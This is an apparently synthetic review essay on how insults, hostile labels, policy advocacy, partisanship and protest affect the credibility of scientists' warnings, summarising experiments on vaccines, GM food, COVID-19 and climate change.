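# Combative Advocacy and the Credibility of Scientific Warnings

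## What makes advocacy combative, and how could it affect belief in a warning?

Combative advocacy means pressing a warning by attacking the people who oppose or doubt it. The attack may be an insult, a hostile label, an accusation of bad motives or a campaign that treats doubters as enemies. Scientists, doctors and campaigners have argued this way about vaccines and climate change, and so have some people who warn about artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether combative advocacy makes an audience more or less likely to believe a warning and act on it.

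For an experiment on vaccination, Yuan (2017), in *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles*, wrote a neutral and an aggressive version of a newspaper-style column. The neutral version addresses "parents who do not vaccinate their children" and blames an "unskeptical acceptance of information", while the aggressive version calls them "dumb parents" and blames an "inability to form rational thought". The aggressive version also calls unvaccinated children "walking biohazards". Both versions give the same facts: vaccines do not cause autism, a community is protected only while enough of its members are immune, and old diseases are coming back.

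Yuan defines aggressive communication as intense language combined with an attack on a person. Both columns describe diseases "returning with a vengeance", which is intense language but isn't aggressive under this definition because it attacks nobody.

### Five things that people run together

The aggressive column also replaces "vaccine-skeptics" with "vaccine-deniers", so a reader who dislikes the column could be reacting to the insults, the label or both. Public arguments about how scientists should behave conflate even more things.

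Taking a position on policy is not combative in itself. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues wrote a text in which a fictional Dutch professor tells readers to get rid of their garden tiles and explains why, without attacking anyone. Worst-case emphasis differs from both combativeness and taking a position on policy. It means making the most extreme plausible outcome the main message. A doctor who opens a talk on measles by talking about the children it kills is doing this, but may still be courteous to the parents in the room.

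Insults and labels both attack a person, but a label also makes an allegation, which may be true or false. Calling someone a denier, for example, alleges that the person rejects strong evidence in bad faith or against reason. "Skeptic" is the neutral word for anyone who doubts a warning, whatever the reason. *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, an article about a dispute in conservation science, cautions that honest critique can be hard to distinguish from denialism, especially when the critic works in another discipline. It also cautions that false accusations may erode trust in science.

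Disruptive protest need not involve insults. In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, Capstick, Thierry and colleagues describe protesters who block investment banks with their bodies or paste scientific papers to government buildings. Such a protest becomes combative when the protesters treat doubters as enemies. These distinctions matter because evidence about one tactic does not carry over to another. Evidence that a professor can safely recommend greener gardens, for example, does not show that he can safely insult his neighbours.

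Much of the debate about taking positions uses four idealised roles for scientists that the American policy scholar Roger Pielke describes in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007). The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. The science arbiter, as naturalsciences.ch summarises the role, answers decision-makers' factual questions without telling them what to prefer. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice by arguing for one option. The honest broker, in a definition that The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes, tries to expand or clarify the choices and leaves the decision to others. Pielke thinks advocacy is a noble role in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists pose as neutral while using their authority to push a cause. These roles don't determine tone, since an issue advocate can be polite and a science arbiter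 can insult another witness while answering a factual question.

### Credibility and uptake

Most people cannot check a warning about vaccines or the climate for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. To study how people decide this, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had 237 people read a blog post by a fictional scientist and rate him on pairs of opposite adjectives, such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named expertise, integrity and benevolence. Others call them competence, integrity and goodwill. Aristotle similarly held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will.

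A person can be rated high on one of these parts of credibility and low on another. Ratings of integrity and benevolence were fairly closely correlated (0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match), but ratings of expertise and benevolence were less so (0.37). So a doctor who insults parents might still be seen as knowledgeable about vaccines but no longer as caring about families. Scientists do have a reputation to lose, since *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey that adds openness as a fourth part, puts average trust at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and perceived competence at 4.02.

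Uptake is the attention, belief, or change in behaviour or policy that a warning achieves. It can change without credibility changing, and vice versa. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, found that hostile replies to misinformation looked much less competent but persuaded almost as well as neutral ones. In the Dutch garden experiment, van Sebille and colleagues found that the advocating professor gained credibility, but his readers were no more likely to feel called to act.

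### How an attack could hurt

Psychologists have proposed several ways an attack could damage a warning. The best known in this field is expectancy violation. People expect different kinds of speakers to talk in different ways, and they expect scientists to be measured. When a scientist swears at parents, the breach catches the parents' attention and they judge it. Their opinion of the speaker and the argument falls if they judge the breach badly, and rises if the speaker does better than they expected. AURA Lab's *Language Expectancy Theory*, a short guide to a closely related theory, explains that the direction of the breach matters more than its size.

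How much harm rudeness does therefore depends on the setting. A calm answer to an abusive opponent may come as a pleasant surprise. Schmid and Werner suggest that people on social media may disapprove of hostility but still expect it. If so, a hostile reply doesn't violate their expectations of how people actually behave there.

Reactance is resistance to a message that seems to threaten people's freedom to make up their own minds. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) reviews how it works. A phrase such as "No other conclusion makes any sense" makes people feel that someone is taking a choice away from them. They become angry and think up counter-arguments. Then they restore their freedom by rejecting the message, disparaging its source or holding their old opinion more firmly. This can happen even when the advice is in their own interest.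 Some of the research in the review suggests that commanding language is least effective with people who attach little importance to the topic. This is a problem for warnings, which often have to reach those people.

An attack can also threaten a group. Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, studied how video game players reacted to research linking violent games to aggression. Players who identified more strongly with gamers were more inclined to discredit the research publicly, particularly by criticizing its methods. When the researchers let players affirm the worth of the group, this association disappeared. The unwelcome finding alone was enough to provoke the reaction. An insult to the whole group would probably increase the threat, but that is an inference the studies did not test.

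Finally, combative advocacy can make people suspicious of a scientist's motives. People do not like being fooled, and once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, they wonder why. They may decide that an angry scientist cares more about winning than about being right, and has picked the evidence to suit. Fransen and colleagues point out that dismissing the source takes less effort than answering the arguments. This suspicion is likely to damage the scientist's perceived integrity, so he can lose listeners who never doubted his expertise.

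### How an attack could help

Scientists who warn calmly of a catastrophe can also mislead, because some listeners will conclude from their tone that things cannot be so bad. Capstick and colleagues, all of whom have taken part in or supported climate protests, argue that scientists who risk arrest clearly signal that they believe the evidence. Organisers quoted in Scientific American add that scientists' presence makes it harder to dismiss protesters as extremists. Insulting an opponent harms the speaker less than being arrested does, so it should be a weaker signal of belief. Still, Schmid and Werner cite research in which aggressive speakers seemed more authentic, and they suggest that anger can show an audience how outrageous the opposing position is.

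Conflict may also attract attention. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million posts by American news media and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to political opponents was associated with about 67% higher odds of the post being shared. But a word referring to an opponent is not always an insult, and people may share a post without believing a warning in it. Solidarity and agreement can attract attention too. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports that expressions of solidarity became much better predictors of engagement after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal in July 2024. Van Witsen, in *Scientists behaving badly*, summarises an experiment in which readers paid more attention to news of scientists agreeing than to news of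 them quarrelling.

Combative language may appeal to people who already support a cause. Communication researchers writing in The Conversation described an experiment on the phrase "war on science" in which liberals who found the article they read aggressive rated scientists as more credible, while conservatives who found it aggressive rated them as less credible. The researchers say an aggressive tone may sometimes get existing supporters to donate or take other action, but they have seen no evidence that it wins new supporters.

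Finally, an attack may discredit opponents who deserve it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave students a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by criticism of the research or the researcher. Learning that the researcher had a financial conflict of interest reduced support for a claim by 0.59 points on a six-point scale. Learning of a flaw in the research itself reduced it by 0.63, which is statistically no different. Calling the researcher sloppy, or saying that he had studied at a poor university, made almost no difference. So a specific charge about honesty or money seems to work much better than a general insult to someone's ability. Such a charge can be relevant, as when a company pays an expert to dispute the dangers of its product, but anyone can make one, including a company that wants to discredit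 an honest scientist.

### Four audiences

An attack on a skeptic usually has more than one audience, and its effects on them may differ.

Most experimenters study the undecided public, and much practical advice is written for persuading them. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes guidance from the World Health Organization's European office for people who face a vocal vaccine opponent in front of an audience. The guidance, which offers a way to be firm without being abusive, is to correct the facts or expose the opponent's rhetorical tricks, and to avoid giving the opponent centre stage.

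Committed opponents are harder to persuade. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* did not recruit deniers, on the ground that they are less willing than the general public to change their minds. Hostility might still silence committed opponents, and is sometimes meant to, but those who fall silent have not changed their minds and may still vote, fund a campaign or refuse a vaccine.

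People look to other scientists to judge whether a warning is sound. Van Sebille and colleagues note that many scientists don't speak out because they fear reprimands from their institutes or peers. Schmid and Werner mention that scientists who were personally attacked during the COVID-19 pandemic became less willing to speak in public. If those who issue a warning reprimand or attack colleagues who disagree, they may lose useful criticism, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether silent colleagues agree or are just being cautious.

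Decision-makers can act without being persuaded. A minister may dislike a group of protesters and doubt much of what they say, yet still give way because voters are watching. Capstick and colleagues cite the Extinction Rebellion protests in London in 2019, after which the British parliament supported a motion to declare a climate emergency.

### Three views of what works

Many communication researchers hold that combative advocacy reduces trust. The article in The Conversation compares scientists with politicians. A candidate who attacks a rival has time to repair the damage with supporters before the next election, but science needs continuous support from all parts of the political spectrum. This is a good argument where a lack of trust prevents action, but it has less force where a government already accepts the warning and does nothing because action would be expensive.

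Others think that politeness lets organised doubt win. Organised doubt is a deliberate campaign, usually by an affected industry or political group, to make settled findings look unsettled. Such a campaign can succeed just by delaying action. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* argues that politicians overwhelmingly ignore what life scientists report, while the situation gets worse every year. Capstick and colleagues call the faith in sober evidence from an honest broker "conveniently unthreatening to the status quo". The record of ignored warnings shows that calm evidence has often not been enough, but not that harsher warnings would have done better. Capstick and colleagues also defend peaceful disobedience, which is different from insulting people by calling them morons.

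The third view is that tone matters little compared with interests and evidence. Schmid and Werner come closest to it. They write that people deny scientific findings because the findings threaten their economic, social or psychological interests, and politeness will not remove a threat to someone's income. In their experiments, whether anyone answered the misinformation mattered more than how politely they did so. They also offer a reason for caution, which is that hostility lowered perceived competence. That should have made the replies less persuasive, so something else about hostility may have made them more persuasive. A small overall effect could then be the sum of two larger, opposing effects.

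### Why history alone cannot settle the matter

If a scientist attacks the skeptics and the government then acts on the warning, that doesn't show the attack helped. Nobody can observe what the government would have done if the scientist had been more polite. For example, the British climate motion of 2019 followed disruptive protests, but school strikes, elections and the weather also influenced politicians in those years.

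Warners are also most combative where an industry or a political party is already resisting them. Combative campaigns may therefore do worse than courteous ones because they faced more resistance to begin with, just as patients who have emergency surgery may die more often than other patients because they were sicker. A simple comparison can then make combativeness look harmful when it isn't. It can also make combativeness look more effective than it is, if campaigners grow bolder once they sense that they are winning.

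These difficulties affect all five historical cases below: nuclear winter, the ozone layer, genetically modified food, the Y2K computer bug and pandemics. The prevention paradox further complicates some warnings. When people heed a warning and so avert the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm, and those who issued it may lose credibility even though they were right.

Experimenters supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning participants to read either an insulting text or a neutral one. This makes the experiments less realistic, since participants typically read one short text by an invented speaker and report an opinion or an intention straight afterwards. Such experiments cannot show how years of public quarrelling affect a scientist's reputation. The historical cases, despite their faults, are better evidence of that.

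## How do audiences react when scientists insult their opponents?

People like a scientist less when he insults his opponents than when he makes the same points calmly. Experimenters have found this repeatedly, with different topics and audiences. Their results are less consistent on whether insults make an argument seem weaker, and they conflict on whether people become less willing to follow the scientist's advice.

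### Liking and trust

Yuan tested the column about "dumb parents" on 288 American parents of young children, along with the neutral version and a polite one that calls skeptics "some of our friends". On a seven-point likability scale, the parents rated the aggressive writer 3.43, the neutral writer 4.27 and the polite writer 5.19.

In a second experiment, 416 Americans who shopped for groceries and followed science or health news read a column defending genetically modified (GM) food. The aggressive version was headlined "GMO Alarmists Are Misinformed Idiots" and called opponents "dirtbag, alarmist weasels". The neutral version was headlined "GMO Skeptics Are Misinformed". The writer's likability rating was 4.56 in the neutral version and 3.02 in the aggressive one, a drop almost twice as large as in the vaccination experiment.

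Yuan told some of these readers that the writer was Dr Alex Johnson, a food scientist, and others that he was Mr Alex Johnson, a father of three. Readers found insults much more surprising from the scientist, rating them 5.81 out of 7 for expectancy violation, against 3.89 for the father. The father's insults surprised them no more than a neutral column by the scientist did (3.94). Insults also lowered the perceived quality of the scientist's column more than the father's. But there was no statistically reliable difference in how much aggression harmed the two writers, so it is not clear that insulting opponents does more damage to scientists.

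Yuan and Besley (2018), in *Talking aggressively about GMOs?*, report two similar experiments with 229 and 268 people. Aggression again made a scientist less likable. Smiling made the ratings worse, and the scientist's gender did not matter.

Insults damage some parts of credibility more than others. Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, asked 222 German trainee teachers to read a newspaper article in which two educational scientists disagree about PAVLOV, a fictional program for teaching vocabulary. The neutral and uncivil versions contained the same arguments, but a scientist who "replied" in the first "retorted aggressively" in the second. Trainees who read the uncivil version rated the two scientists 0.27 standard deviations lower on expertise, 0.65 lower on integrity and 0.76 lower on benevolence. By a common rule of thumb, the first difference is small,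 the second medium and the third nearly large. The trainees still largely believed that the scientists knew their subject. Schmid and Werner's hostile speakers, however, looked much less competent.

Even mild rudeness can reduce trust. In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) showed people an online scientific debate. They varied whether one debater was a scientist or a lobbyist, and whether his language was neutral ("methodological mistakes") or aggressive ("really dumb methodological mistakes"). Viewers found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible, and they felt they had learned less from the debate. They also trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist, but found his information just as credible. That equal credibility is surprising, since a financial conflict of interest reduced support for a claim in Barnes and colleagues' experiment.

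In two later experiments on health forums, *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* and *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, König and Jucks found that enthusiastic or positive language also made writers seem more manipulative and their claims less credible. Audiences may therefore distrust angry scientists partly because they distrust anyone who seems to be trying to persuade them. However, Yuan's polite writers were more likable than the neutral ones, so people do not penalise every departure from a neutral tone.

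Humour doesn't seem to remove the problem. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist discussing geothermal energy with gentle satire, harsh satire or none. Listeners found the satirical clips more aggressive, and the more aggression they heard, the less they trusted the scientist. A University of Utah summary describes the results as a paradox, because satire can also amuse and engage an audience.

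### The argument and the people under attack

Because a disliked writer might still be convincing, Yuan also asked readers how believable, logical and compelling they found each column. The aggressive vaccination column scored 4.88 out of 7, and the neutral one scored 5.54. For GM food, the scores were 3.87 and 4.91. Polite language made the writers more likable than neutral language did, but it did not significantly improve how readers rated their arguments.

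Yuan and Besley also found that aggression lowered perceived quality in both their experiments. *Does being a jerk work?* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) is the exception. It reported two studies of science blogs in which aggression made the scientist less likable but might have improved how people rated the message. Yuan discusses older research in which people found speech without hedges and hesitations more powerful, which might explain such a benefit. But the benefit did not appear in the four later experiments on vaccination and GM food, so it is probably unreliable or limited to particular texts.

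Tkotz and colleagues asked trainees whether a school should use PAVLOV. On a scale from 1 to 100, those who read the neutral article averaged 63.0 and those who read the uncivil article averaged 62.2. The two groups were also about equally confident. Readers of the uncivil article more often thought that the scientists had a personal conflict, but they were just as likely to think that the two were relying on different research results, so the insults had not distracted them from the substance. This is weak evidence about persuasion, though, because the scientists were equally rude and took opposite sides. If rudeness made each of them less convincing, the two effects could have cancelled out.

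An insult may also hurt its target, which is sometimes the purpose. In an experiment by Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart, summarised by Van Witsen, 1,995 Americans read news stories about scientific findings. Some stories reported agreement among researchers, some reported civil disagreement, and in others an outside scientist dismissed a "garbage study" by "idiot authors". Readers of the hostile stories had the least trust in both the critic and the researchers he attacked. An advocate who badly wants to discredit someone might accept being trusted less as a result.

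Readers trusted science as a whole less after seeing scientists disagree than after seeing them agree, but hostile disagreement lowered trust no more than civil disagreement did. Chinn and Hart think that people who rarely see scientific debate mistake disagreement for failure. If so, scientists cannot protect the reputation of science just by being polite to each other.

### Whether people act

*It's Global Warming, Stupid* (Yuan and Lu, 2020) reports a 423-person online experiment on science blogs. A more aggressive style provoked more reactance and violated more expectations. The violation helped explain how the style affected people's intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways.

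In *Exploring the Influence of Aggressive and Target-Framing Messages on Proenvironmental Behaviors*, Yuan and Kuehl (2023) varied the tone of environmental messages and whom they blamed. One of their two experiments used a blog article about water shortages in California. An aggressive headline began "Face the damning facts, people!", while a neutral one, addressed to politicians, included "Please face the facts". The researchers then asked how willing readers were to take private actions, such as replacing a lawn with drought-tolerant plants, and public ones, such as signing a petition for investment in water infrastructure. Aggression violated readers' expectations, which made them less willing to take either kind of action. Blaming politicians rather than the public made no difference.

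The same research also found that aggressive language could strengthen people's intentions when it did not violate their expectations, as Torres Vera explains in *Do climate change communications need more f***ing aggression?*. Torres Vera gives the example of Bill Nye, an American science presenter who swore at viewers and called them "idiots" on a television comedy show in 2019. Viewers of such a show presumably expect some swearing, so Nye may have risked less there than he would have in a lecture, though neither experiment tested this.

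### The "COVIDiots" experiment

The most cited evidence that insults can help a scientist comes from the pandemic. For *Call them COVIDiots*, Chu, Yuan and Liu (2021) recruited students at universities in Texas, Illinois and New York between 29 April and 14 May 2020, when many Americans were under stay-at-home orders. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or did not finish, 464 participants remained.

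Each student read a doctor's letter about the pandemic. The researchers varied whether the doctor worked locally or in another state, and whether he attacked people who objected to measures such as the stay-at-home order. In the neutral letter, the doctor says that "we will get there" if everyone follows instructions based on science. In the aggressive one, he says that we will get there as long as human "stupidity and selfishness" do not cause further delay.

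Chu and colleagues expected the effect of the insults to depend on how close a reader felt to the doctor. People tend to explain a stranger's behaviour by his character, but the behaviour of someone close to them by the circumstances. If a stranger steps on your foot, you may think he is clumsy, but if a friend does it, you are more likely to blame the crowded room. They therefore predicted that students who felt distant from the angry doctor would decide he was hostile, while those who felt close to him would decide the situation must be urgent.

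The researchers measured closeness by asking students how similar the doctor seemed to them and whether he thought and behaved like them. Students also rated how far the letter violated their expectations, how likable the doctor was and how dangerous COVID-19 seemed. To measure compliance, the researchers asked about students' support for three restrictions, such as closing non-essential businesses, and their intentions to follow five pieces of advice, such as wearing a mask. Most answers were on five-point scales.

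The insults violated students' expectations, raising the average violation score by 0.77 points. Students who felt distant from the doctor rated his tone a greater violation than those who felt close to him, but closeness had no detectable effect on how much the insults raised the score. The more distant students felt, the more strongly a violation was associated with disliking the doctor. Among roughly the half of students who felt closest to him, a violation was associated with seeing COVID-19 as a greater risk, and students who saw a greater risk were more willing to comply. Disliking the doctor had no detectable effect on compliance.

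Among the students in general, aggression was also associated with a rise of 0.20 points in support for the restrictions and 0.14 in intentions to follow the advice. These figures seem to exclude the effect of violated expectations, which would reduce the gains to about 0.14 and 0.11. There was little room for large gains because the students' average scores were already high, at 4.28 for the restrictions and 4.46 for the advice.

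Chu and colleagues conclude that aggression can signal urgency when the audience feels close to the speaker. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If closeness matters, violated expectations should affect perceived risk differently in close and distant students, but the test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect was significant among the closer students and not among the more distant ones, but that can happen by chance even when the two groups do not really differ. The effect of insults through violated expectations and perceived risk was also tiny. Among students who felt close to the doctor, it raised support for the restrictions by 0.039 points and intentions by 0.018.

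The researchers also did not really control who felt close to the doctor. Moving him to another state made him seem more distant only to the roughly 37% of students with the least empathy, so most of the variation in closeness came from the students. A student who already supported the lockdown would probably say that a doctor defending it "thinks like me". The experiment may therefore show that insults are less harmful, or slightly helpful, among people who already agree with the speaker. The researchers did not ask the students why they thought the doctor was angry, so the link from his anger to urgency is the researchers' interpretation.

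### Do supporters enjoy the insults?

If agreement is what matters, people who share the speaker's view should react better to insults in other experiments too. The results are inconsistent. *Should Scientists Talk About GMOs Nicely?* (Yuan, Ma and Besley, 2019) found that how people's existing attitudes to GM food affected their ratings depended on the writer's style. Chu and colleagues describe research on GM food in which people preferred an aggressive communicator to a polite one only if they already favoured the technology.

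That preference may be a reaction to the politeness as much as to the insults. Yuan's polite column for the dissertation calls it "understandable" that opponents do not accept the evidence that GM food is safe. A supporter of GM food could find this too generous, and might have preferred a neutral column to both the polite and the insulting ones. The 2019 article and the dissertation's GM experiment also both had 416 participants and manipulated the same things. The article is probably a second analysis of the same people, so the two should not count as independent findings.

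In the vaccination experiment, the more a parent favoured vaccination, the more the aggressive column violated their expectations compared with the polite one. Yuan suggests that parents who already agree find the aggression unnecessary. However, parents' attitudes to vaccination did not change how much the aggression affected their ratings of the writer or the argument.

In the climate experiment, Yuan and Lu found that liberals responded more negatively to the aggressive message than conservatives did. American liberals are usually more worried about climate change, so the most likely supporters seem to have reacted worst to the insults. In the "war on science" experiment, however, liberals who noticed aggression rated scientists as more credible. Advocates therefore can't assume that insults will please their own side.

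### How much of this survives

Two groups of researchers produced most of these experiments. Yuan is an author of all the experiments on vaccination, GM food and COVID-19, and of two of the climate studies, while König and Jucks and most of Tkotz and colleagues worked at the University of Münster. Each group tends to reuse its own methods, so a weakness in a method can recur in several papers. For instance, Yuan and Chu and colleagues measured expectancy violation partly by asking whether the writing was "appropriate" for a scientist or doctor. Someone who answers no has already expressed disapproval, so if they also dislike the writer, this does not prove that surprise caused the dislike.

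The audiences also didn't know the speakers. Readers had little to judge Dr Alex Johnson by except that he called people idiots. Someone who has admired a scientist for years might forgive one outburst, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm to a well-known figure. Yuan's participants spent only about ten minutes on the vaccination survey and thirteen on the GM food survey, which is too short to show the effect of repeated insults.

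None of the researchers checked whether participants went on to vaccinate a child, stay at home or sign a petition. Yuan also did not ask the parents what they intended to do, and lists this as a limitation. Students took part in the COVID-19 and PAVLOV experiments, and older or less educated people might react differently. Chu and colleagues call for tests on a more diverse population.

Many of the insults are about committed skeptics, but this research includes hardly any of them. Parents in the vaccination experiment rated vaccination 6.03 out of 7 on average, so few can have been firmly opposed. Readers of the GM column were much more doubtful, with an average of 3.56, and aggression hurt the writer more with them. This could mean that insults do more harm among skeptics, but the topic and wording also differed. No one tested government officials, who may care more about voters or costs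 than about a scientist's manners.

The loss of liking and trust is still hard to explain away. It appeared with both written columns and a video debate, among parents, shoppers and trainee teachers, and it was often large. Most of the evidence also suggests that insults make an argument look weaker. The effects on opinions and intentions are less certain, because they were small or absent in some experiments and varied in direction in others. People can also dislike the messenger without ignoring the advice, as the students who read the angry doctor's letter did.

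## Do scientists lose credibility by taking sides or joining protests?

A scientist who calmly recommends a policy usually loses little or no credibility, and sometimes gains some. Insults made speakers less likable in almost every experiment. Even polite scientists can lose credibility if they back a remedy that people resent, seem to support a political party or, in some experiments, break the law in a protest.

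### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed each of over 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview he had given. The posts ranged from a statement of fact about carbon dioxide levels to calls for specific measures, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

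One of the researchers writes in The Conversation that people found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for cuts at coal plants, as when he described new evidence. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants, and Eos describes that loss as slight. The researchers think the policy a scientist supports may matter more than whether he supports one.

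Wilson's advocacy was mild. Participants saw him announce an interview but did not see the interview, and they rated every post as more scientific than political. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), against treating them as "a green light for scientists to publicly say or do anything" without considering the repercussions.

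*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested how much the policy matters. In the study, 2,453 American adults read an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the danger. Others also read a mild proposal, such as putting up hand-washing signs in restaurants, or a controversial one, such as a law requiring all Americans to get a flu shot every year.

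The call for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. None of the mild proposals lowered it, and severe weather alerts raised it by 0.28 points and tax rebates for solar panels by 0.30. These figures come from Beall, Myers and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), which fixed errors in the data without changing the conclusions.

Controversy alone does not explain these results. A proposal to restrict coastal building was more controversial than weather alerts, yet it raised Wilson's credibility almost as much (0.26). The controversial proposals on climate change and marijuana made no detectable difference. Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory vaccination feels more personal because it would apply to everyone, whereas many Americans own no property near the coast.

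The researchers also asked participants why they thought Wilson had written the article. People who read any proposal were more likely to think he wanted to persuade them, but those who thought so did not find him less credible, and for flu and climate change they found him more credible. Participants tended to give him lower ratings if they thought he was promoting himself. The call for compulsory flu shots made people more likely to suspect that his political views had motivated him, and less likely to think he wanted to serve the public. However, the researchers could not randomly assign these beliefs, so some participants may have suspected bad motives because they already disliked Wilson.

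Persuasion may harm scientists' credibility mainly when it is unexpected. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney on trust in climate scientists. A persuasive message raised trust among people led to expect persuasion and lowered it among people led to expect plain information. This fits expectancy violation theory and suggests that scientists who want to recommend something should say so openly.

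Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, tested the effect of adding a recommendation to a finding. In September 2022, they showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about a real study of face masks. One version reported that masks could reduce COVID-19 transmission, hospitalisations and deaths. The other added the study authors' recommendation that everyone in the United States start wearing masks immediately.

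Agley and colleagues expected the recommendation to reduce trust, but it had no detectable effect on any of their five measures. For example, participants rated the scientist's credibility 4.96 out of 7 with the recommendation and 4.87 without it. On one measure, liberals seemed to trust the scientist more if he made the recommendation, and conservatives less. That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the other four measures didn't show this pattern, so it may be due to chance.

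Participants' politics mattered much more than the wording. Credibility ratings fell by about 0.26 points with each step towards the conservative end of the political scale. Surprisingly, given how divisive masks were by 2022, recommending them did not harm credibility, while calling for compulsory flu shots did. Perhaps anyone who said that masks work already seemed to be taking a side. People may also resent a legal requirement more than advice.

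In surveys, many people say they approve of advocacy by scientists. Van Sebille and colleagues summarise a 2021 survey by Cologna and colleagues, in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought that climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Respondents thought a hypothetical scientist who did this would be less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy.

Americans are more divided when the question is about scientists in general. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 51% agreed that scientists should take an active role in public policy debates. Agreement was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans.

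In an experiment by van Sebille and colleagues, advocacy raised a professor's credibility only slightly. The 996 Dutch respondents gave him average credibility ratings between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, whether he advocated greener gardens or only gave the facts. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined groups that had seen different illustrations. It came mainly from higher ratings of his sensitivity, while ratings of his competence and expertise did not change.

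The advocating professor also told readers that he had removed the tiles from his own garden. Readers may have liked this personal story, or that he followed his own advice, more than the recommendation itself. People who were less concerned about climate change found him slightly less credible when he advocated. People with mostly tiled gardens, who had the most to change, seemed to feel more called to act after reading the neutral text, though this could be due to chance.

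### Looking partisan

Scientists can recommend a policy without revealing which party they vote for, but many make their politics clear on social media. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) examined the Twitter posts of almost 98,000 American academics between 2016 and 2022. About 44% expressed a political opinion on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

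The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles contained political views based on real tweets. Participants rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. For moderate views, the penalties were 9% for Republicans and 7% for Democrats. Participants were also 42% less willing to read an opinion piece by a strongly Republican scientist and about 11% less willing to read one by a strongly Democratic scientist. A separate sample of 2,000 Americans produced the same main findings.

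These averages hide large differences between audiences. Democrats found Democratic scientists about as credible as neutral ones but distrusted Republican scientists. Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican scientists and lost some confidence in the most conservative ones, though less than in Democratic scientists. Scientists who share their audience's politics may therefore lose little credibility by revealing their views.

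The much larger penalty for strongly Republican scientists may have arisen partly because climate action was one of the five topics. Some people may have disliked the politics of a scientist who opposed it and also thought he was wrong about the science. Part of the 39% would then be a judgement on his competence.

Journalists, who help decide whose warnings reach the public, reacted similarly. Alabrese and colleagues asked 135 journalists from several countries to rate the same kinds of profiles. The journalists found Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. For Democratic scientists the difference was 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones had a comparable bias against Democratic scientists.

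In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues separated political research from political identity by showing people profiles of economists who differed only in what they shared online. When economists shared research that suited Democratic views, Democrats found them more credible and Republicans found them less credible. Both effects were stronger when the economists also signalled that they were left-wing. So a scientist may lose some credibility with one party just by publicising an unwelcome result, and lose more by seeming to belong to the other party.

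Scientific institutions can take sides too, as the journal Nature did when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Alabrese and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2023) showing that such endorsements can polarise people's views of the publisher and of science as a whole. An endorsement is riskier than a policy recommendation because it sets the journal against the other candidate's supporters, who can't accept its judgement without giving up their own choice.

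Scientists may also look partisan even when they try not to. The March for Science, a series of rallies in 2017, was meant to present science as a nonpartisan cause. The researcher writing in The Conversation warned beforehand that people might see it as a protest against President Trump. Thürmer and colleagues describe a survey by Motta, conducted just before and after the rallies, in which liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' became more negative. Other political events at the time may have contributed to these changes, since the study was not a randomised experiment.

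### Joining a protest

Scientists' protests range from orderly marches to blockades. For *Scientists as activists*, Finnerty (2026) spent two years with Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British network of about 400 natural and social scientists. In April 2022, members glued themselves to the windows of a government department and pasted scientific papers to the building. Police arrested eight people. A year later, members walked at the front of a legal march and invited passers-by to ask them about climate science. They often wear lab coats to show that they are protesting as scientists.

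Activists hope that scientists' expertise will make protests more effective. Blessed Chidhoni, who leads climate work at the organisation Afrinype, describes scientific expertise combined with public activism as "a powerful force for driving policy changes" (Euronews, 2025).

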